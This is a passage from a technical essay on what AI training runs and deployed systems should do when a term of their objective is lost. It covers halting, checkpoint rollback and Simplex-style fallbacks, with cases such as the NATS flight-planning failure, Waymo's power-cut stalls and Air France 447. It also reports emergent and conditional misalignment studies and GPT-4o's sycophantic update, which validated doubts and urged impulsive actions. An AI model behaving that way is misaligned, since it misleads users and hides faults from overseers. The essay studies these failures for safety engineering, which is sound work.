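where β is the weight on the penalty. Suppose two continuations were equally likely to begin with, a cheerful one with a reward of 1 and an explicit one with a reward of −1, and β is 0.5. With the correct reward, the ideal model prefers the cheerful text by about 55 to 1. With the sign of the reward reversed, it prefers the explicit text by the same ratio. If the reward were lost and counted as zero, the two would be equally likely again, as in the original model.

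Losing the penalty would have done more harm than losing the reward. The reward trains the model for tone, and the penalty is a side term that preserves the quality of the language. The paper's samples from a model trained for positive sentiment without any penalty are gibberish, with phrases such as "easily easily easily". They are rare direct evidence of what happens when a side term is missing, although this one was missing from the start rather than lost partway through.

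Ziegler and colleagues suggest that a mechanism like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets factory workers stop the production line, could have prevented the incident. Any labeler who saw something wrong could have stopped the training, even without understanding the code. In some of the team's experiments, labelers rated the model's latest output throughout the run, so they could have seen the change hours before the researchers woke up.

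A stop cord halts a run only if somebody pulls it, whereas a de-energise-to-trip system halts the run when a signal is lost. The cord gives no protection when an automated reward model has replaced the labelers and nobody is reading the output. A stricter rule would let a run continue only if someone had approved a sample of its text within the last few hours. Machines would then sit idle overnight. If approval expired at midnight and the next person arrived at eight, a 256-GPU run would lose about 2,000 GPU-hours.

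A known-answer test would have taken less effort. Run on the reward after the faulty code had processed it, the test would have shown a cheerful passage scoring below an explicit one, and the program could have paused by itself. The paper also recommends collecting human ratings in batches, with training in between, mainly because this simplifies the software and makes quality control easier. People could also inspect the model during each pause in training.

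### When other people depend on the system

Stopping is riskier once a system is in use. Suppose an AI agent is moving £500 between two accounts and loses its fraud score after withdrawing the money from the first but before depositing it in the second. If it stops there, it may prevent a fraud, but the customer's money is in neither account.

The failure of the UK's flight planning system on 28 August 2023 shows how widely the effects of a halt can spread. The system prepares flight plans for air traffic controllers. According to the Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), the failure began with a valid plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The software searched for the point where the flight would leave UK airspace and chose a waypoint coded DVL. That code belongs to both Deauville in France and Devil's Lake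 in North Dakota, and the airline's plan included the one in North Dakota. The flight therefore appeared to leave UK airspace before entering it.

The software stopped processing plans so that it wouldn't pass corrupt data to the controllers. The backup took over, ran the same software on the same plan and also stopped. All this took about 20 seconds. NATS, the company that runs the service, says in its own investigation that the primary system "had not failed, but had acted as programmed".

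The halt protected the aircraft, and the Civil Aviation Authority's review panel found no reports of safety incidents resulting from it. But staff could enter only about 60 plans an hour by hand, while the automatic system typically handled 800 in a busy hour. Four hours of stored flight data gave them some time, although the data became less accurate as flights changed routes and timings. NATS limited traffic to 360 flights an hour from 11:00 and to 30 an hour from 13:00. The system was working again by 14:30, and the last restrictions ended at 18:03. The disruption affected more than 700,000 people, and the panel put the likely cost at £75 million to £100 million.

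NATS argued that stopping was the safest option because the software couldn't tell whether the problem affected one plan or many. The error had also prevented the software from completing the checks it needed to pass the plan to a person. The supplier added that the system mustn't lose any message, because later messages amend earlier ones. The panel still concluded that the design should have handled such data better, for example by quarantining it.

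For a single bad plan, the panel's argument is stronger, because setting that plan aside for a person to examine would have let the system keep processing the others. NATS's concern becomes more serious if several plans fail in quick succession. A design could address both by setting aside the first few plans that fail and halting if the failures continue. An AI service that checks a safety score for each request could do the same, holding back a request whose score is missing and stopping only when many scores are missing.

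The halt also lasted longer because the faulty plan stayed at the front of the queue. Each time engineers reconnected the system, it received the plan and stopped again. They contacted the supplier only after four hours, which then worked out how to move the plan to a separate queue. A training run could get stuck in the same way if one answer crashes its judge every time the run resumes. Chen and colleagues' system guards against such loops by treating a second failure in the same step as a sign of a fault in the code. It then restarts the whole job so that engineers can investigate.

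### Waymo's cars in the San Francisco power cut

A fleet can create a similar problem when many vehicles become cautious at once. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco hit 130,000 homes and businesses and left traffic lights dark. Fortune (2025) described videos of Waymo's driverless cars stopping at dark lights and failing to cross. Some stopped in the middle of intersections, and other drivers had to swerve around them.

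Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation before proceeding. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the power cut, which also caused a surge of requests. The resulting backlog delayed some cars and added to the congestion. Waymo later paused its service and directed the cars to pull over and park.

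Suppose a company can answer 100 requests for help a minute from its robotaxis and normally receives 20. If a power cut raises that to 120, the queue grows by 20 a minute. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and a new request takes six minutes to reach the front. Asking for help is reasonable for one car, but it works badly when the same event makes hundreds of cars ask at once. California Insider's *Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stopped, Blocked Roads During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reports that Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving vehicle safety, asked what would have happened in an earthquake and pictured thousands of robotaxis blocking the road.

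Waymo's cars lost an outside signal and the flight planning software received data it couldn't interpret, so neither system had lost a term of its objective. The lesson about halting still carries over fairly well, because the consequences of a stop depend on what the system was doing and who relied on it, whatever the reason for stopping. Many AI agents may also share one safety judge. If it fails and every agent halts and asks for human help, the queue of requests could grow as it did in San Francisco.

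### Immediate and gradual halts

A system can stop at once, continue to the next safe point, or finish the work it has accepted while refusing anything new.

| System | Stop at once | Stop at the next safe point | Refuse new work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training run | Abandon the current update | Complete the update if all its scores are valid, then pause | Finish and save the answers in progress, but start no more |
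| Storeroom robot | Freeze in mid-movement | Put down the box, then stop | Finish the current shelf, but start no other |
| Payment agent | Leave the transfer as it is | Complete or reverse the transfer, then stop | Complete every accepted transfer, but accept no more |

Stopping at once minimizes the time the system runs without the lost term. It is usually best for training, where abandoning an update does no harm. The other two options let the system tidy up, but it has to do so without the lost term. Finishing the shelf is probably safe if the robot was working carefully, but if it has just switched to reckless work, finishing could do as much damage as the designers were trying to prevent.

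Waymo told its cars to park at the next safe point and paused the service by refusing new work. NATS also restricted departures while continuing to handle aircraft already in the air, which couldn't wait for the software to recover.

Process plants prepare different levels of shutdown in advance. Lundteigen describes a local system that stops machinery and closes valves without cutting the electricity, and an emergency system that can shut down the main power. On offshore platforms, the highest level also sends people to assembly points to prepare to evacuate, and each level triggers those below it. An AI system could similarly begin by refusing new work and move to a stricter halt if the term still isn't being computed.

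Continuing to a safe point also needs a time limit, because a system that never reaches a safe point would otherwise never stop. A payment agent, for example, might have 30 seconds to complete or reverse a transfer before it stops and sends the details to a person.

### False alarms and disabled halts

Lundteigen acknowledges that fail-safe equipment may stop more often when nothing dangerous has happened. People who repeatedly have to restart a system after needless halts may disable the halting mechanism. This can be worse than having no such mechanism if others believe it still works. Foord and Howard list overrides, or "defeats", among the issues for trip systems, but they give no figures on how often operators use them.

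Waymo's response to the power cut shows that disruptive stops create pressure to relax a rule. The company had introduced its confirmation checks as a precaution during early deployment. After the power cut, it began giving the cars more information about power cuts so that they could proceed "more decisively". That may well be an improvement, since better information can replace some of the confirmation requests, but the same pressure could lead another company to remove a check it still needs.

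False alarms can make halting impractical. In the earlier example, the healthy damage sensor missed 2 percent of its readings at random, which produced 1,960 false alarms over 100,000 updates when the program reacted to every first miss. If each one caused a full restart of 403 seconds, the run would lose about 219 hours, or more than nine days, and few teams would leave the halt switched on.

Shortening the halt removes much of the reason to disable it. If the program waits five seconds for the next reading, the same 1,960 interruptions add up to less than three hours. It can reserve a full shutdown for outages that continue.

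Better detection also helps. Chen and colleagues found that fault detectors designed for ordinary language-model training can flag an idle GPU as broken. In reinforcement learning, a GPU may be idle because the model is waiting for an outside tool, so such a detector could restart a healthy job endlessly. When a machine has produced nothing for 60 seconds, their system sends it a message and treats it as failed only if it doesn't reply.

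Engineers can also combine several checks. Suppose each check raises a false alarm on 1 percent of days and misses 5 percent of real losses, and the checks fail independently:

| The system halts when | Days with a false halt | Real losses missed |
|---|---|---|
| One check raises an alarm | 1% | 5% |
| Either of two checks does | 2% | 0.25% |
| Both of two checks do | 0.01% | 9.75% |
| At least two of three checks do | 0.03% | 0.7% |

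Halting only when at least two of three checks raise an alarm reduces both missed losses and false halts compared with a single check. The improvement depends on the checks being independent, which the two UK flight planning systems were not. Three copies of one program could all miss the same loss or raise the same false alarm. The acceptable number of false halts depends on how much harm a missed loss would do.

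Some overrides are legitimate, for example when engineers know that a scorer is down for maintenance and the run doesn't currently need it. The override can follow the same principle as the halt by expiring unless someone renews it. An engineer might disable the check for one hour, with a recorded reason and a visible warning. The check would resume after that hour even if everyone forgot about it.

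## When should the system return to a checkpoint?

Halting a training run prevents further learning without the lost term, but the policy keeps what it has already learned. Repairing the sensor corrects the rewards for new actions, but the policy still needs further training to unlearn the habits it picked up while the term was missing. A rollback removes those habits directly by replacing the policy with a copy saved before the term was lost.

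If the system learned nothing during the outage, it has nothing to roll back. This applies to a run that paused at the first missing reading and to a deployed system with a fixed policy.

Once the missing term returns, further training may only partly undo what the system learned without it. Suppose the storeroom robot learns without its damage term until it works recklessly 98 percent of the time, quickly 1.9 percent and carefully 0.1 percent. When the sensor returns, reckless work scores −6, so the robot soon gives it up. Careful work scores 6 and quick work scores 4, but the robot tries quick work 19 times as often, so it may settle on quick work before it has tried careful work enough to learn that it scores higher. A checkpoint from before the outage would still have the careful habit.

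### Dating the loss

Suppose the trainer saves a checkpoint every 100 steps. The damage term stops being computed after step 1,030, and the alarm goes off at step 1,240.

| State of the run | Updates made without the damage term |
|---|---|
| Checkpoint at 1,000 | 0 |
| Checkpoint at 1,100 | 70 |
| Checkpoint at 1,200 | 170 |
| Alarm at 1,240 | 210 |

The checkpoints at steps 1,100 and 1,200 include updates made without the term, so the run has to return to step 1,000. It loses 240 steps, 30 of which were sound. An engineer who assumed the fault began when the alarm went off would resume from step 1,200 and keep 170 bad updates.

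An AI system can't find the right checkpoint by trial and error. *Soft Errors Detection and Automatic Recovery based on Replication* (2020) deals with computing errors that corrupt a program's saved state. Restarting from a corrupted checkpoint makes the same error reappear, so the recovery system can keep stepping back to earlier checkpoints until the error disappears. When a training run resumes from step 1,200 with a repaired sensor, every new reading is correct, so the readings don't show whether the fault had already affected that checkpoint.

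The training curve may not reveal the fault either. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) found that faulty hardware could move a model's weights away from their correct values while the training loss, the usual measure of progress, stayed similar. If the missing term is a penalty, the total reward may even rise.

Engineers therefore have to use logs to find when the term stopped being computed. The most useful record is the number of valid scores in each update. The scorer's list of failed requests can confirm the time. For a frozen sensor, the relevant time is that of the first repeated reading.

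A plausible but false value leaves no gap in the logs. If the trainer saved its samples with their recorded scores, engineers can rescore some of them with the repaired scorer and look for the first mismatch. They can start in the middle of the suspect period and halve it each time, so eight comparisons are enough to search 240 steps. Halving works only if the fault was continuous. If engineers still can't tell when the fault began, it is safer to assume the earliest plausible step. In the example, a loss that might have begun at step 980 would send the run back to 900 and make it repeat 100 more steps.

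If the system detects a fault quickly, it usually doesn't need to return to a checkpoint. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, found that recomputing the latest step was an effective remedy for harmful hardware errors if the program caught them immediately. Some faults are also obvious when they occur. According to *COPUS* (2026), Google's PaLM model had about 20 sudden jumps in its training loss. Each time, the team went back to a checkpoint about 100 steps before the jump and skipped the data that had triggered it. After a scorer outage, the run can normally reuse the data, since the fault was in the scoring.

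### How many checkpoints to keep

Saving more often does little about late detection. Aupy, Benoit and colleagues (2013), in *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing*, calculate the average time lost to each silent error as

half the checkpoint interval + detection delay + time to restart.

With an interval of 100 steps and a delay of 210, that comes to 50 + 210 = 260 steps plus the restart. Halving the interval saves only 25 steps. Aupy and colleagues show that the best interval is roughly

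√(2 × time to save × average time between errors),

which doesn't depend on the detection delay. If saving takes 3 seconds and a term is lost once a week, the formula gives about 32 minutes.

The delay determines how far back the saved checkpoints must go. *Recomputation Enabled Efficient Checkpointing* (2017) points out that two checkpoints are enough if the delay is never longer than the interval between them. In the example, the delay is more than twice the interval, so the two latest checkpoints are both contaminated. If no clean checkpoint remains, the run has to restart from the beginning.

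Aupy and colleagues also give an upper limit on the chance of this. If delays follow an exponential distribution, a common model for waiting times, the limit for a given error is

e^(−(number kept − 1) × interval / average delay).

With an interval of 100 steps and an average delay of 210:

| Checkpoints kept | Greatest chance that none is clean |
|---|---|
| 2 | 62% |
| 3 | 39% |
| 5 | 15% |
| 10 | 1.4% |

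Frequent saving can leave the program without a clean checkpoint if it keeps only a fixed number of them. Intervals of 30 minutes or 100 steps have been common in language-model training, but *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that saves after every step and slows training by less than 0.9 percent. Chen and colleagues consider this practical in reinforcement learning because one step can last minutes or even hours. Saving every step protects very well against crashes. But a program that keeps only the last ten of these checkpoints can go back only ten steps, and in the example it would have no clean copy about 95 percent of the time. It should also keep some older checkpoints, such as every hundredth.

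Testing the scorer just before each save is better still. Aupy and colleagues show that this always leaves a correct checkpoint to return to, provided the test catches every error. In the example, a known-answer test at step 1,100 would have exposed the dead sensor, and the run would have gone back to step 1,000, losing 100 steps instead of 240. An intermittent fault could still pass the test and contaminate the checkpoint.

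### What to restore together

A training run consists of more than the model's weights, and the other parts also change during an outage.

| Part of the run | What goes wrong if it isn't restored |
|---|---|
| Model weights | The policy keeps what it learned without the term |
| Optimiser state | Updates keep pushing in the direction of the outage |
| Step count, learning-rate schedule and position in the data | Updates are the wrong size, or the run skips or repeats data |
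| Running averages | The program scales new rewards or inputs by figures from the outage |
| Adaptive penalty weight | It may still be near zero, so the restored term hardly counts |
| Stored samples | False zeros go on teaching the policy that damage is free |

The optimiser is the part of the trainer that sets how far each weight moves. A common one, Adam, keeps a running average of recent gradients (the directions in which the weights should move) and another of their squares. At the usual setting, the first average keeps 90 percent of its old value at each step, so after 210 updates without the damage term it consists almost entirely of gradients from the outage. *SPAM* (2025) simulated a single very large gradient and found that it affected the first average for about 50 steps and the second for more than 200. A lost term wouldn't normally produce such a spike, so it would affect the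 averages less.

Discarding the optimiser state can also harm training. *LLMTailor* (2026) warns that resuming from a checkpoint without it can cause large spikes or noisy updates. Mitra (2026), in *When Is Availability-Aware Training Worth It?*, measured the effect on a small language model whose training was repeatedly interrupted. Restoring the full state gave exactly the same result as uninterrupted training. Without the optimiser state, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 24.86 to 25.61 when the pauses were short and frequent. One rollback would probably do less harm than many interruptions, so if no clean optimiser state exists, resetting it to zero is likely to be better than keeping the contaminated one.

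Software may not catch a restored state that mixes parts from different steps. *Why Atomicity Matters to AI/ML Infrastructure* (2026) shows that the optimiser could never have reached such a state in a valid run, yet the program loads it without checking. Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Plumbline*, found five faults in current training software that changed the state on resuming, none of which raised an error. In one, the optimiser's step count wasn't restored, which shifted the training loss by as much as 3.7 percent compared with a run that had never stopped. Normal variation between such runs was no more than 0.02 percent. They test for such faults by comparing the state right after saving with the state after loading, bit by bit.

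Some training libraries leave parts of the training state out of a checkpoint unless the programmer asks for them. *Examples*, a page in the documentation of the reinforcement-learning library Stable-Baselines3, tells users to save the running averages separately. The library's ordinary save command also omits the replay buffer, a store of past experience that some agents learn from repeatedly. According to a reply in *Load/save replay buffer*, a forum thread started by axr8716, performance often drops after a restart because the buffer is empty.

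After a term is lost, keeping the replay buffer can be worse than emptying it. Suppose the buffer holds the last 1,000 steps of experience, and the program recorded zero damage for 210 of them during the outage. If engineers restore everything else but keep this buffer, 21 percent of the samples the robot learns from will still come from the outage, and the last of them won't leave the buffer for another 1,000 steps. Engineers should therefore delete those samples or correct their scores.

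If separate machines generate the answers using their own copies of the policy, they also have to load the restored weights, or they will keep using the contaminated policy.

According to *LLMTailor*, a full checkpoint is at least seven times the size of the model stored at 16 bits per weight. For a model with 8 billion parameters, that is at least 112 gigabytes, so ten checkpoints would need more than a terabyte. Teams that delete old checkpoints to save space should first confirm that a newer one is clean.

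### Scoring stored samples later

A training run can avoid the need for a rollback by postponing its updates. The system saves the model's outputs during the outage, computes the missing term once the scorer is back, and only then trains the model on those outputs. This is often simple for a language model, because a safety judge can score a saved answer later. A robot's damage to shelves can also be scored later if a camera recorded the shelves, but not if the only evidence was a vibration that nobody recorded.

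Samples go stale as the policy is updated, regardless of how much time passes. If the trainer makes no updates during a ten-hour outage, every stored answer still comes from the current policy, and the first update afterwards is unaffected. The remaining samples become stale as the trainer works through the backlog. With 50 stored batches and one update per batch, the last batch comes from a policy that is 49 updates old.

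Trainers can correct for this by weighting each answer by

probability under the current policy / probability under the policy that wrote it.

Small changes in token probabilities multiply over a long answer. If the current policy makes each of 200 tokens just 1 percent more likely, the ratio for the whole answer is 1.01²⁰⁰, or about 7.3, so a few answers can dominate an update. The trainer also has to save the original probabilities along with the answers. Chen and colleagues note that many training systems learn from slightly old samples and accept a small loss of accuracy, but limit how old the samples can be. After an outage, the system can apply the same limit to the backlog and replace any answers that are too old with fresh ones.

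After a rollback to step 1,000, the stored samples from steps 1,200 to 1,240 are poorly suited to updating the policy, because a very different policy produced them. But they may include many examples of reckless work, which a careful robot almost never produces. Once they have correct scores, they can help train a damage estimator for the next outage.

### Whether further training can replace a rollback

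Retraining with the restored term would be attractive if it reliably removed what the policy had learned without it. The closest evidence comes from work on emergent misalignment, in which training a language model on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as insecure code, makes it misbehave on unrelated questions. The experiments then test whether good training repairs the damage, although these models learned from bad examples rather than from a reward with a missing term.

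Training on correct examples often removes the misbehaviour, at least on ordinary tests. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that a small number of correct answers suppressed it, even if they came from a different subject. The paper warns that this may not hold for other kinds of misalignment. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), which alternated bad and good training, misbehaviour fell sharply after just 40 good examples. The paper interprets this as a sign that both the misalignment and its repair may be brittle and superficial.

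In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found a more serious problem. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 harmless conversations. The models could pass the standard tests but still misbehaved when a question contained cues from the insecure-code training, such as a request to format the answer as Python code.

Another of their experiments resembles a partial outage because it mixed good and bad examples from the start. When 20 percent of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4 percent of the time, but 22.3 percent of the time when instructions asked for the Python format. If a damage sensor had failed only in the glassware aisle, a retrained robot might similarly look careful everywhere except there. Engineers who choose to retrain should test the model in the situations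 where readings were missing.

The choice of training data also matters. In *Correct, Don't Delete*, Epifano (2026) tried to repair a model that had learned from bad medical advice. A short round of training on corrected medical answers reduced misaligned answers by 12.5 percentage points more than the same amount of training on general conversation. This suggests that a robot should relearn on shelves where careless work causes damage, because ordinary work in an empty aisle would teach it little.

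Epifano also tried changing the data before training. Deleting a quarter of the bad answers lowered the misalignment rate from 28.5 to 26.8 percent, a drop too small to distinguish from chance. Correcting those same answers lowered it to 19.5 percent. This somewhat supports rescoring samples instead of discarding them, although a corrected answer gives a model more information than a corrected score does.

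The evidence for returning to a clean starting point is stronger. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) examined checkpoints during training and found that models mastered the intended task before they became misaligned, so an earlier checkpoint may keep most of the useful skill. Only 2 of the 12 open models it tested became misaligned consistently. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) trained new policies from scratch on repaired rewards and got near-optimal results in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. However, the glucose policy got worse when training lasted much longer than the repair process had.

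Repeating 240 steps is usually worth it to avoid hidden changes in the system's behavior. Retraining makes more sense when no clean checkpoint exists, or when the missing term went unnoticed for so long that a rollback would discard months of work.

### What a rollback can't undo

Returning to a checkpoint restores the system but does not undo the effects of what it did during the outage. If the robot broke jars, they stay broken. An AI agent may also have sent messages, spent money or given advice that harmed someone.

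Restoring an agent to a checkpoint can repeat the harm. Suppose an agent emails 300 customers and then returns to a checkpoint from before the first message. It no longer remembers sending the emails, so it may send all 300 again. The record of completed actions must be stored outside the checkpoint, and the agent must check it before resuming.

Database engineers have long dealt with a similar problem. A database groups related changes into a transaction, which it can cancel without a trace until the changes become final. After that, other programs may have used the new values, so restoring the old ones could cause further errors. Engineers instead use a compensating action, a new transaction that offsets the first. For example, a bank corrects a mistaken payment with a refund, and both entries remain in its records.

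For a job with several steps, programmers can prepare a compensating action for each step, a design known as a saga. Suppose a travel agent program reserves a hotel, buys a train ticket and emails the itinerary. If it loses its spending check after buying the ticket, it works backwards, refunding the ticket and then cancelling the hotel. It can't unsend an email, so the email should come last.

Compensation is often incomplete. The train company may keep a fee, and an apology doesn't make a customer forget a message. Each compensating action needs a reference number so that a retry after a network failure doesn't issue the refund twice. An agent that has lost a side term should follow the prepared list of remedies or ask a person, because it would choose any remedy of its own without that term. If an action could injure someone, the only adequate protection is to stop it beforehand, because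 no later payment reverses an injury.

### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

After an update made GPT-4o sycophantic, OpenAI restored an earlier version in a product with hundreds of millions of users. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In its second, from 2 May 2025, it attributed the sycophancy to the weakened reward signal described earlier.

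According to the second account, OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it started the full rollback, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable. Some users therefore had the updated model for up to five days. OpenAI acknowledged that the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Restoring the earlier version couldn't undo those replies or anything people had done because of them.

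OpenAI could choose a version to restore more easily than engineers can after a silent loss, because the previous release had already been in public use and the release date marked the change. The repair was harder than after an outage, when engineers can rerun the lost steps with the same formula once the sensor works. As far as OpenAI's accounts show, all its signals had been arriving, so training again from the earlier version with the same mix of rewards would probably have produced the same sycophancy. The company said it was revising how it collects feedback to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

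## What should a conservative fallback do, and can it be trusted?

Some systems have to keep working while a term of their objective is missing, because people depend on them or because they can't stop safely. A halt would leave them idle, and a rollback repairs a system only after the outage, so they need a conservative fallback. Designers have to prepare it in advance, because a system that has lost a side term can't use that term to judge a new plan.

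### The Simplex architecture

Control engineers have a standard design for switching to a safer way of operating, called the Simplex architecture. Crenshaw (2008) traces it to a 2001 paper by the computer scientist Lui Sha and describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. It has three parts:

- A capable controller does the work as well as it can. It may be a neural network, and nobody has to prove that it is safe.
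- A simple controller performs less well, but engineers can verify that it keeps the system safe.
- A decision module checks each action the capable controller proposes. It hands control to the simple controller while that controller can still recover.

The design depends on switching early enough. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it satisfies every safety constraint and operating limit. The recoverable region is a smaller set of admissible states. If the simple controller takes over inside this region, the system will stay inside it. A robot moving at full speed toward a shelf ten centimetres away is in an admissible state because it hasn't hit anything yet, but it is outside the recoverable region because no controller can prevent the collision.

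Suppose the storeroom robot's simple controller does nothing but brake, slowing the robot by 1 metre per second every second. From a speed of v, the robot needs v²/2 metres to stop. The decision module checks ten times a second, and between checks the capable controller could speed the robot up by as much as 0.1 metres per second. The module therefore has to switch while the robot still has some distance to spare:

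| Speed | Distance needed to stop | Distance at which to switch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 0.50 m | 0.71 m |
| 2 m/s | 2.00 m | 2.41 m |
| 3 m/s | 4.50 m | 5.11 m |

For example, if the robot is moving at 2 metres per second, it could travel 0.205 metres before the next check and speed up to 2.1 metres per second. It would then need another 2.205 metres to stop.

The recoverable region is rarely this easy to calculate. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) concludes that the safety of the switch is limited by how well engineers can describe the region. In some designs, engineers work out the switching conditions beforehand. In others, the system checks each proposed series of commands as it runs, and uses a stored safe plan if the check takes too long.

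Engineers also disagree about how much they must prove about the backup. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), some thoroughly verify the backup, the monitor and the switching rule. Others make no assumptions about the backup, and build systems that keep calculating safe paths as they run and can return to the latest one at any time.

*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the guarantee holds only if the simple controller and the decision module both run correctly. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha add that Simplex handles software failures well but may not work after a physical failure, because the machine no longer behaves as its designers assumed. For example, if a worn brake slows the robot only half as strongly as assumed, and the robot switches at 2.41 metres while moving at 2 metres per second, it will hit the shelf at about 1.3 metres per second.

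Losing a term changes the problem in two ways. The capable controller may still be working perfectly, so the decision module has to respond to the validity flag as well as to the robot's position. The loss can also happen at any moment, so even while the sensor works, the robot has to stay in states from which the fallback can recover. Suppose the robot can lift a stack of six boxes but needs damage readings to put it down safely. If the sensor fails mid-lift, it is too late to switch to careful work. Designers would have to rule out such stacks even when the sensor is working, which would reduce performance somewhat.

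### Fallbacks for the storeroom robot

The most direct fallback is a list of actions that designers know to be harmless even without the measurement. For the storeroom robot, the list contains only careful work, which scores 6 and was the best choice anyway. In a room where quick work broke nothing, quick work would have scored 8 under the full formula, so following the list would lose 2 points. The list leads to the same choice as assuming the worst about every action without a good record, but it doesn't require a damage figure.

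Calling a fallback "known to be harmless" requires a lot of evidence. Even if careful work has broken nothing on 300 shelves, the chance of damage could still be about 1 percent per shelf. At that rate, 300 shelves in a row would go undamaged about 5 percent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The definition of careful work also has to cover everything that could cause damage. If it limits only the robot's speed, the task value still rewards carrying more boxes at once.

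A system that keeps learning can instead stay close to an earlier policy that people trust. Suppose the trusted policy works carefully 90 percent of the time, quickly 9 percent and recklessly 1 percent. During the outage the robot learns from task value alone, with a penalty of weight β for moving away from that policy. By the formula given earlier for OpenAI's fiction-writing model, each way of working ends up with a probability proportional to

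trusted probability × e^(task value / β).

| Policy | Careful work | Reckless work | Average damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted policy, unchanged | 90% | 1% | 0.26 |
| β = 10 | 88% | 1.5% | 0.33 |
| β = 2 | 74% | 6% | 0.89 |
| β = 0.5 | 3% | 84% | 6.97 |

The penalty hardly reduces the damage unless it is strong. It measures changes in probability, not harm. At β = 2 the robot still works carefully most of the time, but reckless work is six times as common as before and causes more than half the damage. Running the trusted policy unchanged is safer if the robot can do without learning for a while.

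Another option is to reduce the system's speed or scope. Clearing half as many shelves an hour halves the damage, but the task values per hour fall to 3, 4 and 5, so reckless work still ranks first. Limiting the arm's speed reduces the damage more, because an arm at half speed hits with a quarter of the energy. Reducing the scope could mean sending the robot to an aisle of empty cardboard boxes, where even reckless work does little harm. An AI agent that manages files could similarly keep permission to read them but lose permission to delete them.

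The robot can also hand over to a person who can see the shelves and so can choose careful work without the sensor. A person who sees only the task value on a screen has the same reason as the robot to prefer reckless work. People need time to understand what has happened, so the robot should already be working carefully, or standing still, when it asks for help.

The system also needs a rule for leaving the fallback. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the decision module returns control to the capable controller once the system is safe and stable. After a lost term, the readings must also be valid again, and a single valid reading is weak evidence that the fault is gone. If a loose cable drops half the readings at random, a given five in a row will all be valid about 3 percent of the time, and a given twenty in a row about once in a million.

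### A fallback that doesn't fail with the term

A fallback must not depend on the lost signal or share the signal's cause of failure, because the outage would then disable the fallback too.

A fallback's dependence on the signal can be hard to see. For example, the robot's careful mode might use recent damage readings to decide how tightly to grip a box. Even a fallback that never reads the signal can fail for the same reason the signal does. If the damage score comes from a camera and the careful mode uses the same camera to judge distances, one dirty lens disables both. The UK flight planning system and its backup had the same weakness.

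Even a small overlap in what causes the damage scorer and the fallback to fail can greatly increase the time that both are down. Suppose each is unavailable 1 percent of the time. If they fail independently, both are down at the same time 0.01 percent of the time, or less than an hour a year. If a tenth of the scorer's outages come from a network fault that also takes down the fallback, that rises to about 0.11 percent, or more than nine hours a year.

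Designers can look for such links by causing the failure on purpose. They can unplug the damage sensor to test whether the fallback needs its readings, and cut off the whole server or network to test for shared causes of failure.

### Air France 447 and the handover to the crew

Air France flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. According to the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the measured speeds no longer agreed.

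The aircraft's flight controls detected the problem and worked as designed, according to Flight Safety Foundation. They rejected the speed data, disconnected the autopilot and automatic thrust, and switched to a mode with fewer protections against leaving the safe range of flight. The loss wasn't silent, and the planned fallback was a human crew.

The captain was resting, and the disconnection surprised the two copilots. The one at the controls pulled the nose up sharply, and in less than a minute the aircraft had left its safe range. It stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift, and hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the speed readings failed.

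The copilots had a suitable procedure, which relied on the aircraft's pitch (the angle of its nose) and engine thrust. Pilots can set both without knowing the airspeed. They wouldn't have needed it for long, because no cockpit display showed a wrong speed for more than about a minute. The copilots said they had lost the speeds, but neither called for the procedure. They had no in-flight training at high altitude in either using the procedure or flying by hand. No fault message clearly indicated that the measured speeds disagreed. The bars that guide a pilot's steering disappeared and came back several times, which may have led the copilots to believe their actions were right.

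The BEA criticised this fallback's assumption that a crew would keep control of the aircraft, diagnose the fault quickly and find the right procedure. The event that removed the speed readings also surprised the crew, so their ability to respond failed along with the instruments. Earlier crews had repeatedly failed to apply the procedure after losing their speed readings, but the aviation industry's reporting systems hadn't identified the pattern.

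The stall warning, one of the aircraft's safeguards, also depended on the lost signal. It uses the angle at which air meets the wings, and the aircraft treats that angle as invalid when the measured speed is below 60 knots. The warning then stops, even if the aircraft is still stalling. It could restart when a pilot's correct action raises the speed, which makes that action seem like a mistake. However, the warning did sound continuously for 54 seconds, and neither copilot mentioned it.

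Losing airspeed differs from losing a term in an objective because airspeed is an input to the controls, and people supervising an AI system usually have more than a minute to respond. Taking over without warning is difficult for much the same reasons in both cases, so a handover message should name the missing term, describe what the system is doing now and recommend the next step. It might read "No damage readings since 14:03. Working carefully. Check the sensor cable." Recipients should practise responding, and their employer should record how often they respond correctly.

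### The Cruise car that pulled over

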